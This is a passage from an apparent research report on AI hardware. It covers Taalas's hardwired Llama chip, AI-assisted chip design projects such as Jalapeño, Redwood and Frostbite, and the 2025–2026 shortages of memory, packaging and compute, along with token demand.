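Jalapeño can load any language model that fits in its memory, but Taalas's HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. The chip stores the model in mask ROM, a type of memory whose contents the factory fixes through the pattern of the wiring. The Next Platform (2026) quotes Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, as saying that one transistor both stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it. The chip therefore never has to fetch weights, and it needs no high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging or liquid cooling.

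The chip is fixed when it is made, with three exceptions. A small amount of ordinary memory holds each conversation's cache, operators can set how long a conversation may be, and they can load low-rank adapters, which are small tables of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour for a particular task.

Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* gives the HC1's speed as 17,000 tokens a second for one user. In *AI inference cast in silicon*, the news site heise online reports getting almost 16,000 from the public demonstration. On the same model, heise lists about 1,900 for Cerebras, the fastest of the other specialised systems, and 230 for Nvidia's H200.

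A roofline calculation shows why a single conventional chip can't match this. With two-byte weights, the model takes up 16 gigabytes, which the H200 can read at most 300 times a second. Even with three-bit weights, generating 17,000 tokens a second one at a time would require reading 51 terabytes a second, more than three times what Jalapeño's memory can deliver.

But this is the speed for one user, and a GPU produces most of its output by serving many users at once. If an H200 served 256 conversations averaging 1,500 tokens, it would read 16 gigabytes of weights and about 50 gigabytes of caches at each step, which takes around 14 milliseconds. Its total output could then reach about 18,500 tokens a second under ideal conditions, slightly more than the HC1 produces for one user. Taalas has not said how much more the HC1 produces when several users share it. The HC1 would still respond much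 faster and probably use less energy, since it draws about 200 watts by the company's figures and an H200 is rated at 700. Bajic says the HC1 is also 20 times cheaper to build, but this advantage is much harder to judge without knowing how many users each system in the comparison was serving.

The HC1's answers are also somewhat worse. Taalas stored the weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Bajic acknowledges that this reduces quality compared with the same model on a GPU. He says the second generation, HC2, will use standard 4-bit numbers.

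Each new model requires a new chip, but only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Bajic, of Taalas, says the company can turn a model it has never seen into working hardware in two months, but so far it has shown only one model on one chip. He also says that 24 people built the first product for $30 million.

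Large models would need many chips. Bajic told The Next Platform that the next generation could hold 20 billion weights per chip, so a model with a trillion weights would fill 50 chips. Taalas has simulated DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives the result as about 12,000 tokens a second for one user, or 83 microseconds per token. Spread over 34 chips, that leaves each chip about 2.5 microseconds to do its share of the work and pass the result on. A simulation can easily underestimate delays that short.

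In February 2026 Bajic promised a mid-sized reasoning model for the spring and a frontier model, on HC2 chips, for the winter. In August the chip company AMD agreed to buy Taalas, and its announcement mentioned neither model (AMD, 2026). The purchase closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). AMD plans to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. In Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026), the analyst doubts that the HC1 line will continue in its present form. He or she thinks AMD mainly wanted the two-month design process and the engineers, and might use them to harden only part of a GPU for a large customer's workload.

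### How long a model has to last

A chip that can run only one model becomes worthless when people stop using that model, while a GPU can move on to the next. Suppose the fixed chip does N times as much work per month as a GPU of the same price. The GPU lasts L months. The model stays in heavy use for M months after its release, and the fixed chips take D months to arrive. The fixed chip does more work over its life if N × (M − D) is greater than L, which means:

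M > D + L / N

With GPUs that last four years, the model would have to stay in use for at least this long:

| Advantage of the fixed chip (N) | Chips arrive after 2 months | Chips arrive after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 26 months | 33 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | 19 months |
| 10 times | 7 months | 14 months |
| 20 times | 4 months | 11 months |

When the advantage is large, most of the required time is spent waiting for the chips, so Taalas's two-month turnaround matters about as much as its efficiency. When the advantage is only twofold, faster delivery doesn't help nearly enough. The formula covers the purchase price. Savings on electricity need no minimum lifetime, because a retired chip uses no electricity.

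The case against fixed chips is that few models will meet these conditions. Llama 3.1 came out in mid-2024, so it was about a year and a half old when the HC1 appeared, which heise calls quite old for an AI model. Newer models may also give equally good answers with less computation. If a new model needed a tenth of the compute after one year, a GPU running it would have caught up with a fixed chip that started ten times ahead. A fixed chip needs heavy traffic as well as a long-lived model, since a single HC1 at full speed would generate nearly 1.5 billion tokens a day.

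The reply is that many customers don't want their model to change. TechInsights notes that businesses typically pick a specific model and build software around it, so the provider has to keep that model running for a long time. TechInsights uses this to explain why OpenAI will keep a mixed fleet, with older models staying on Nvidia's hardware, but the same reasoning applies to a chip with one model built in. A company that has thoroughly tested a model for sorting insurance claims may see a replacement as a risk, even if it scores better on benchmarks.

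Models may also become good enough for some jobs. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, recalls that years of faster and larger airliners before the Boeing 747 led some people to expect commercial space travel. Airliners stopped getting faster because passengers were content with the speed they had and flying faster would have cost too much. Users of translation or transcription models could likewise become content with the models they have. This seems much less likely for programming and research, where users still switch quickly to whichever model is best.

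Both arguments can be right about different customers, so the size of each group matters. Neither side gives figures for how long a typical model stays in heavy use. AMD's purchase shows that a large chipmaker thinks the technology is worth billions of dollars, but AMD's plan to combine it with GPUs suggests that the company doesn't expect fixed chips to take over most of the work.

In such a combined system, a fixed chip might be particularly well suited to running the small draft model used in multi-token prediction. The draft model has to be very fast, but it can make mistakes because the large model checks every guess. A draft model built into silicon could stay useful after the large model changes, as long as enough of its guesses were still correct. AMD has not announced a product of this kind.

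Chips like Jalapeño and the TPU face a milder version of the problem. They lose their advantage only if models stop relying on the operations these chips do best, and matrix multiplication has dominated neural networks since before the first TPU. The risk grows with each further assumption the designers build in. For example, if future models need memory, arithmetic and communication in a very different ratio from the one Jalapeño provides, part of the chip will go unused.

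### Which of these chips can train

The TPU is the only one of the three that companies use to train large models. Google built the 8t for training, and the 8i can also train models. Jalapeño is for inference only, and OpenAI says it will keep using chips from Nvidia and others for both training and inference. The HC1 can't train its model because the weights are part of the wiring. Its adapters can change, but someone has to train them on other hardware first.

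An inference chip could still help train a new model. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI could in principle use Jalapeños to generate the model's answers and GPUs to adjust the weights, copying the new weights to the Jalapeños after each update. The HC1 could be used this way only if the training were limited to the adapters.

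## Cases of AI helping to design chips

Custom AI chips normally take several years to develop, according to Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. OpenAI and a startup called Architect Labs now use AI for a large part of the design work. How much sooner better hardware arrives depends on how much of the development time is spent on design.

### The stages of a chip project

Chip design begins with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast and on how much power. Engineers then describe the circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which defines the numbers the chip stores and what happens to them in each clock cycle. Electronic design automation (EDA) software translates the code into standard cells, small ready-made groups of transistors, and estimates their area, power and speed.

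| Stage | What happens | What AI has done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Architects choose the chip's tasks and overall structure | Proposed a whole architecture, in one simulated project |
| Circuit description | Engineers write the RTL code | Rewritten circuits to make them smaller or faster, and written complete designs |
| Verification | Engineers look for errors with simulations and mathematical proofs | Written the tests and the proofs |
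| Layout | Engineers and software place the circuits and wires | Placed large blocks on chips that went into production |
| Tape-out | The company sends the final layout file to the manufacturer | Helped teams get there sooner |
| Fabrication | A factory builds the chip in layers, and advanced packaging joins it to its memory | Not shortened it in any of the design projects described here |
| Testing | Engineers run the first samples, fix faults and write software | Written much of the software |
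| Volume production | Factories make the chip in large numbers and operators install it | Not shortened it in these projects either |

Engineers can fix an error found during verification by changing the code, but if they find it in the first sample chips, they may have to send a corrected design through the factory again, which takes months.

### AlphaChip and the dispute about it

The best-known early case is AlphaChip, which Google used for chip layout. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described it in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). The program places the large blocks of a circuit one at a time, like moves in a game, and at the end receives a reward based on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. After training on earlier chips, it produced layouts in under six hours that the paper rated as good as or better than those of human experts.

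Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce AlphaChip's results in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). In most of their tests, commercial software or simulated annealing did better. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that tries random changes to a layout, keeping every one that improves it and fewer and fewer of those that make it worse. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had not first trained the system on earlier chips, had used far less compute and had stopped training too early. They also pointed out that Google had used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its TPU.

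The reply gives good reasons why the reproduction may have underrated AlphaChip, but the TPUs show only that its layouts are good enough to manufacture. A fair comparison with the best commercial software would have to use the same chip designs and similar amounts of computing power, and Google's designs are secret. Placing blocks is also a small part of designing a chip, which takes years.

### Smaller circuits for Jalapeño and AMD

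Newer language models work mostly on the circuit description. OpenAI described this work in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026). OpenAI began using GPT-4o on Jalapeño in early 2025, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on that account. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder also shrank by about 15% but still took two cycles.

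OpenAI estimates that such changes cut standard-cell area by about 13% in Jalapeño's vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, and by about 10% in its matrix unit, which does the large multiplications. In August, Shan and colleagues had reported 8% for the vector unit, so the figure may depend on which versions of the circuits OpenAI compared.

OpenAI says that tests of the finished silicon confirmed the improvements. Those tests can show that the smaller circuits work, but the size of the saving comes from comparing two designs in EDA software. Measuring it directly would require a second chip with the old circuits.

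The saving across the whole chip is smaller than these percentages. If the two units covered 40% of the die, the changes would free about 4 to 5% of it. OpenAI used the space to add more arithmetic circuits, which mainly help prefill.

OpenAI's models also rewrote circuit descriptions that AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised for the company's flagship GPU. The best results were 14% better on a combined measure of power, performance and area. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports that the companies did a year's worth of development in under five months. That is at least 2.4 times the usual pace, though only for this kind of work.

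The figures for AMD's gains come from design software. AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent to the manufacturer and is saving others for later versions, so measurements on finished chips are not available yet. As 凤凰网 points out, improving particular blocks doesn't improve the whole GPU by the same percentage. A 14% gain on the combined measure may also be mostly a saving in area, with little extra speed. The improvements were below 10% on parts of AMD's next flagship CPU.

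Later projects may gain more from AI than Jalapeño did, because the models have improved a lot since GPT-4o. OpenAI compared several models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, in 9,881 scored runs. When the task was to speed up an existing design, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average score on both processors. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra with a similar token budget.

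All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from a written specification. OpenAI warns against overinterpreting these scores, since the models could leave out features such as performance counters and some extra instructions. The tests also set no area limit and did not check signal timing after layout, though both area and timing matter for a real product. OpenAI and the chip-design software company Synopsys are now training a model, GPT-Synopsys, to use professional design software as an engineer would.

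### Redwood, designed in two weeks

Architect Labs used AI for nearly all the work between the specification and a test board. Two human architects wrote a specification for Redwood, a low-power accelerator intended to run language models in robots and drones. The company's AI system then produced the circuit description, tests, proofs, firmware and other software from that specification in under two weeks. The company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), states that no human intervened below the specification level.

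Redwood runs at 250 megahertz on an FPGA, and in the third week it was running Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 published a translation of the paper, *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*. In it, the company says that the tests covered over 95% of the code and functions in every block, and that the first version loaded onto the FPGA had no hardware faults. When the architects changed the specification, the system produced, tested and installed a new version within 48 hours, except for tests of the entire chip, which took as long as the EDA software needed to run.

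The design time is therefore a result on real hardware, but the performance figures are projections. Architect Labs used measurements from the FPGA to estimate how Redwood would perform if Samsung made it in an 8-nanometre process (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*). The company projects 1.75 times the throughput of the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots, on about 47% less power, or roughly 3.3 times the performance per watt (1.75 / 0.53).

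An FPGA can show that the logic is correct, but not whether signals would travel fast enough through the wires of an 8-nanometre layout or how many manufactured chips would be faulty. A large data-centre chip would also need far more work on layout, packaging and memory than Redwood has had so far.

The paper points out that AI has sped up individual tasks but not yet whole projects. EDA companies report productivity gains of up to tenfold from AI, yet only 14% of chip projects succeed with their first silicon, the lowest share in almost two decades, and 75% run late. One possible reason is that when AI speeds up one task, engineers still have to wait for the next one. Architect Labs' approach is to have one system do all the tasks together.

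### Frostbite, designed without a given architecture

In November 2026 the company gave AI agents a larger role in designing a general-purpose CPU. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes how the agents chose the architecture as well as the circuits. They settled on interaction nets, which represent a program as a graph. Each step of the program replaces one pair of connected nodes. These pairs never overlap, so the processor can replace many of them at once.

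The company's example is a search for ways to place five queens on a five-by-five chessboard. The search takes 3,183 steps, but the longest chain of steps that must run in order is only 262, so on average about 12 steps can run at the same time. A conventional CPU needs extra circuits to find such independent steps while it runs.

The agents first studied research papers and built simple models, which led to a 141-page plan. After they wrote the first circuit description, many of the plan's estimates proved to be very inaccurate, and the project discarded the plan. The agents eventually produced a final layout file, the form in which a manufacturer receives a design.

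According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), humans picked 25 test programs and let the agents tune their design, Frostbite, on ten of them. Across all 25, Frostbite had 4.59 times the performance per watt of an existing core. Downing (2026) notes in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that these are pre-silicon results and that the lead falls to 3.83 times on the other 15 programs. If both figures are averages over the programs, the lead on the ten tuning programs was about sixfold. The 3.83 figure is the better guide to Frostbite's efficiency on programs the agents have never seen.

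The comparison also favours Frostbite because Downing describes the existing core as in-order, which means it starts instructions in the order the program lists them. The fastest laptop and server CPUs rearrange instructions to save time. Some of the test programs were also 64 times smaller than in the standard benchmark, so their data may have fitted unusually well into the small local memories that Frostbite relies on. Even so, a lead of almost four times on unseen programs is large for a first attempt, and a manufactured chip would be worth testing.

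### If design took no time at all

Jalapeño is a good case for estimating the value of faster chip design because much of its schedule is public. The dates below come from OpenAI and Shan and colleagues. The design start date is set at nine months before tape-out, and the last two rows are plans.

| Date | Event | Months since design began |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team | −7 |
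| February 2025 | Initial design begins | 0 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 9 |
| About May 2026 | Engineers start testing the first chips | 15 |
| End of 2026 | First installations | 22 |
| Late 2027 | Most of the volume production | 33 |

If design had taken no time instead of nine months, most of the chips would still have arrived 24 months after the start, rather than 33. Even perfect design software would therefore have made the cycle only 38% faster (33 / 24). The gain would be 69% (22 / 13) if the cycle is measured to the first installations, and 29% (40 / 31) if it is measured from the first hiring and only the design time is removed.

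OpenAI has already made some of the possible gains from using AI to design chips. It halved the typical design time, according to *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026). With 18 months of design, the same project would have taken 42 months to reach volume production instead of 33, so the whole cycle was about 27% faster (42 / 33).

It's unclear how much of this was due to AI. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that Broadcom contributed specialist knowledge while OpenAI did the core design. Nobody has run the same project without AI for comparison, and the models available in early 2025 were much weaker than today's.

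The 38% figure also assumes that AI saves nothing after tape-out, which is probably too pessimistic. AI already helps with the software for the first samples. OpenAI reports that for selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. In under two weeks, the team more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput at some settings.

AI could also save time by catching errors before tape-out. Jalapeño's first samples took about six months to arrive, so a project that has to repeat fabrication might lose about another six months. Avoiding that repeat would save two thirds as much time as eliminating Jalapeño's design phase. OpenAI sent a second version of the chip to the factory, but skipping that version would have meant giving up its better performance per watt.

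The time between tape-out and first systems varies between companies. Nvidia's Rubin taped out in October 2025, one month before Jalapeño, and systems with Rubin chips were starting to reach customers by August 2026, about ten months later. OpenAI planned its first Jalapeño installations for about 13 months after tape-out. Nvidia has made data-centre chips for years and has suppliers and customers ready, which could easily explain the three-month difference.

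Companies also work on several generations at once. OpenAI's second chip is far along in development and the third is taking shape, so a new generation could appear every year even if each one takes almost three years to develop. Faster design would then bring each chip out earlier without necessarily shortening the interval between chips. If chips become about 30% more cost-effective a year, as Epoch AI estimates, having each generation nine months earlier would be worth a one-time improvement of about 22% (1.3 to the power of 0.75). The yearly rate would rise only if each generation also improved more on the last, for instance because AI found better designs or engineers could use results from one chip in the next.

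Faster design would also let designers make decisions later. If design took no time, OpenAI could have fixed Jalapeño's circuits 24 months before most of the chips arrive, instead of starting on them 33 months before, and would have had to guess less about future models. Those 24 months depend mostly on manufacturing and installation. In *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, Peddie expects the main constraints on the chip's use to be hardware supply and data-centre operations, rather than its design.

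## Industry records of chip supply and of how compute is spent

A company with a finished chip design depends on a few suppliers to turn it into working machines. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the processor dies, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then joins the two using its advanced packaging process, CoWoS. The finished chips need a data centre with enough electricity. Company accounts, sales estimates and price reports show roughly which of these steps has limited the supply of compute and how laboratories use it.

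### How quickly the chips have improved

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 32-bit speed in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.67 years, compared with 1.43 years for 16-bit speed. The speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years. This slower growth helps explain why Sandia looked for other suppliers. Release prices doubled about every five years and power consumption about every 15. Together these rates imply that 16-bit speed per dollar doubled about every two years, and 16-bit speed per watt every 19 months.

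The result depends on which chips the researchers count. Studies of a wider range of devices found that 16-bit progress was 26 to 37 percentage points a year slower. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, gives a rate nearly twice as high, but it counts the switch to shorter numbers as a hardware improvement.

Memory has improved less than half as fast, and it has also been one of the hardest parts to buy.

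### Which parts ran short

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI, which concludes that packaging and HBM were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

The big designers' large share of HBM and CoWoS packaging doesn't by itself prove a shortage, because almost all of both goes into AI chips and these designers would take most of it even if there were plenty. The shares are more useful for working out how a designer could get more components. A designer that needs more logic dies can outbid the makers of phone and laptop processors, who use much of the supply. HBM has few buyers outside AI to outbid, so the total number of AI chips can grow only as fast as the memory makers expand production.

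Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then added capacity, and HBM became the tighter limit because the designers were making more chips and putting more memory on each one. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200. By spring 2026 all three HBM suppliers had effectively sold out, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Some of the rise in the four designers' share came from US export controls, which had shut Chinese buyers out of the market. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious limit as chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to the 3-nanometre process.

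The four designers spent about $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of this spending rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at 13 to 14%. If only the price of memory is uncertain, its share was 48 to 56% at the start and 60 to 67% at the end, so the rise is clear. If the prices of all components could be wrong at once, in the directions that most obscure the rise, the two ranges overlap and the rise is no longer certain.

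### How Epoch AI estimates the shares

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and chip designers rarely say how many chips they sell. Epoch AI therefore works out supply and demand separately for each component.

To estimate supply, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from its most advanced processes by an estimated price per wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many dies at once. Since TSMC has about 90% of this market, Epoch AI scales the result up slightly, to 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For packaging, it takes analysts' figures for monthly capacity at the end of each year (35,000 to 40,000 wafers in 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 in 2025) and draws a straight line between them, which gives around 600,000 wafers for the period. For HBM, it uses Micron's estimate of the market in dollars. It also shifts the dates, because factories make the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished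 chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before.

On the demand side, Epoch AI starts from revenue. For example, a designer that earned $30 billion from AI chips at an average price of $30,000 would have sold a million chips. At 15 good chips per packaging wafer, it would have used about 67,000 wafers, or 11% of the supply. If the average price were $36,000, the share would fall to 9%. To allow for this uncertainty, Epoch AI draws every uncertain number at random from a plausible range, repeats the calculation many times and reports the median with a 90% range.

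Epoch AI's model leaves some things out, and its random draws can't correct for them. It adds unsold stock and half-finished chips for Nvidia and AMD but not for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates what Google and Amazon consumed. It also covers only the chip itself, so it would not show a shortage of networking equipment. Epoch AI's explorer gives the designers' share of packaging as 80 to 85%, possibly because that figure describes the period after TSMC had expanded. But the gap between packaging and logic is so wide that an error of ten percentage points would not change the conclusion.

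### The memory shortage in late 2026

In 2026 the shortage spread well beyond AI chips. HBM is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones, so the two compete for the same factories. Han (2026) reported in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* that by June supply was tight for almost every kind of memory.

The market researcher Counterpoint puts worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Shipments rose only about 4%, so the average price must have risen to about four and a half times its level a year earlier (4.69 / 1.04).

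Memory prices are still rising, but more slowly. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, and flash storage prices by 15 to 20%. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* reports that the firm forecasts DRAM increases of 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8% in the second and 0 to 5% in each of the last two. Compounded, these increases would leave DRAM prices 8 to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. The forecast for HBM4 in 2027 is $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, so the memory for a chip with 288 gigabytes would cost between $6,900 and $12,700.

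Average prices don't capture the whole shortage, because many buyers have long-term contracts. Some contracts keep the price within a fixed band, so part of server memory sells below the market rate, according to 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*. Buyers without a contract are worse off. In October, industry sources expected supply from the leading DRAM makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters, Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*. Total shipments were still growing slightly in the third quarter, so the cut presumably applies to the supply left for buyers outside the big contracts. Even a signed contract doesn't always fix the price, since makers of AI servers raised prices by up to 45% months after signing, according to Ferreira (2026) in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*.

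These prices affect how much compute a given budget buys. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the big cloud companies' capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory and flash storage will account for 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If spending in 2025 was 100, the total would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, but the amount left for everything else, such as processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall about 9%, from 105 to 95.

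Less memory is available for consumer products. 蘇 reports that memory makers are cutting production of GDDR6, an older graphics memory, and gradually leaving that market, just as some PC brands are considering it again to save money. Smartphone makers are also getting tight allocations of memory. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) cites a forecast from the research firm IDC that smartphone shipments will fall 16.7% in 2026 while the average phone price rises 27.6%. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) reports that American companies short of ordinary DRAM are considering whether to buy it from China.

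### Why larger expansions take longer

High prices encourage suppliers to build, but building takes time. Epoch AI has argued, using figures from mid-2025, that compute growth will slow because bigger expansions have longer lead times. It defines lead time as the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it.

| What the laboratory has to do | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
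|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

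Lead times slow the growth of compute, rather than just delaying it, because investors fund expansion in stages. Nobody knows what a thousandfold expansion would earn, so investors prefer to pay for a smaller one, see how the products sell, and then decide on the next. Each round takes at least as long as its lead time, and Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had compute worth over $15 billion at the time, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. Extending that trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay it to around 2035.

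The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which Epoch AI raises itself. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and better benchmarks might let investors judge a model before customers do. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months.

So far the slowdown hasn't appeared in spending. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The companies are also committing money before they see the returns on each round of spending. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing shows $518 billion of compute commitments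 that it largely cannot cancel (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*), which is about 13 years of spending at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

These contracts weaken the assumption that investment proceeds in cautious steps. But they don't speed up the construction of factories or power plants, and long lead times are one reason to sign so far ahead. Rising spending can also hide slower growth in compute when memory costs four times as much.

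Electricity has some of the longest lead times. The largest US power plants, of 100 to 1,000 megawatts, have historically taken two to six years to build. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to public company disclosures collected by Epoch AI. OpenAI expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, it needs about ten more gigawatts within two years, the capacity of ten 1,000-megawatt plants. Two years is the short end of the historical range, so most of this power would have to come from plants that already exist or were under construction in 2025. Better chips reduce the problem somewhat. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold, while its electrical capacity grew between nine- and tenfold.

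### Demand for tokens and the capacity to produce them

The severity of a compute shortage also depends on how much compute people want to use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. The 3.4 million chips in the calculation made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

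Epoch AI made a roofline calculation and corrected it using 111 measured runs. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The correction lowered the estimated output of a 72-GPU rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch AI took reports of how many tokens employees at Meta and Apple use and applied them to every software engineer in the world who uses AI daily. The resulting estimate is 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Token counts from Google and from the industry as a whole have been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens grows about 3.4-fold a year. The table shows how long demand would take to overtake supply at those rates.

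| Tokens read and written per request | Supply, tokens written per second | Time until demand is higher, starting from 200 million | Starting from 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 10 months | Already higher |

The length of requests matters as much as the growth rates, since long coding sessions use up capacity much faster than short questions. The high estimate of demand is probably too high for 2025, because it counts the $300 a day that some Apple engineers were allowed to spend as actual spending. The tenfold growth is also doubtful. Many of the extra tokens may come from small, cheap models, and the calculation leaves out other chips and improvements in efficiency.

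Demand for compute can't really exceed supply for years, because prices would rise first, and there are signs that they have. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, although a chip normally becomes cheaper to rent as newer ones arrive. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times, which is the clearest documented case of an AI company rationing its service. It also agreed to pay xAI, a competitor, up to $15 billion a year to rent the entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, a sign that it couldn't easily get the compute elsewhere.

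### Could the shortage become a glut?

Memory makers have built too much after past shortages. When prices are high, manufacturers all expand at about the same time, and prices collapse when the new plants open together two or more years later. *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* (Castellano, 2026) argues that the real danger will come when the plants now under construction start producing. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that fears of a glut had stalled a rally in memory companies' shares. A glut by 2028 is plausible, since expansions begun in 2026 would deliver much of their output around then if they take as long as Epoch AI estimates for upgrading a chip factory.

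The main argument against a repeat of the old cycle is that customers have committed to buying. Burke and colleagues think larger and longer contracts with fewer customers may have ended the cycle, which they regard as bad news for everyone else. But a contract protects the seller only while the buyer can pay. The Culled Criterion's *The AI Shortage That Could Become a Glut*, an article written with AI assistance, suggests that the shortage could end when the smaller cloud companies that borrow to buy GPUs can no longer get loans. Demand would then fall before the new factories were finished. Selling to only a few customers increases this risk, because one cancelled expansion would leave a lot of memory without a buyer.

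TrendForce forecasts that memory prices will rise more slowly, but this doesn't settle whether a glut is coming, since a glut would make prices fall. A better early sign would be large buyers trying to postpone deliveries or renegotiate. A glut of memory might not mean a glut of compute. If advanced logic or electricity were the scarcer input by then, cheap memory would make each AI chip cheaper without letting companies run many more of them.

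### Who uses the compute

Five leading laboratories had only about 38% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, for a total of about 6.1 million out of roughly 16 million in operation. The order is uncertain, since DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The rest of the world's AI compute served other AI companies, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, and many smaller uses.

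These laboratories have therefore increased their compute faster than the supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of it, much as chip designers can outbid phone makers for logic dies, but they can't do so for long. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total supply. For it to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI hardware every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

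### Experiments and final training runs

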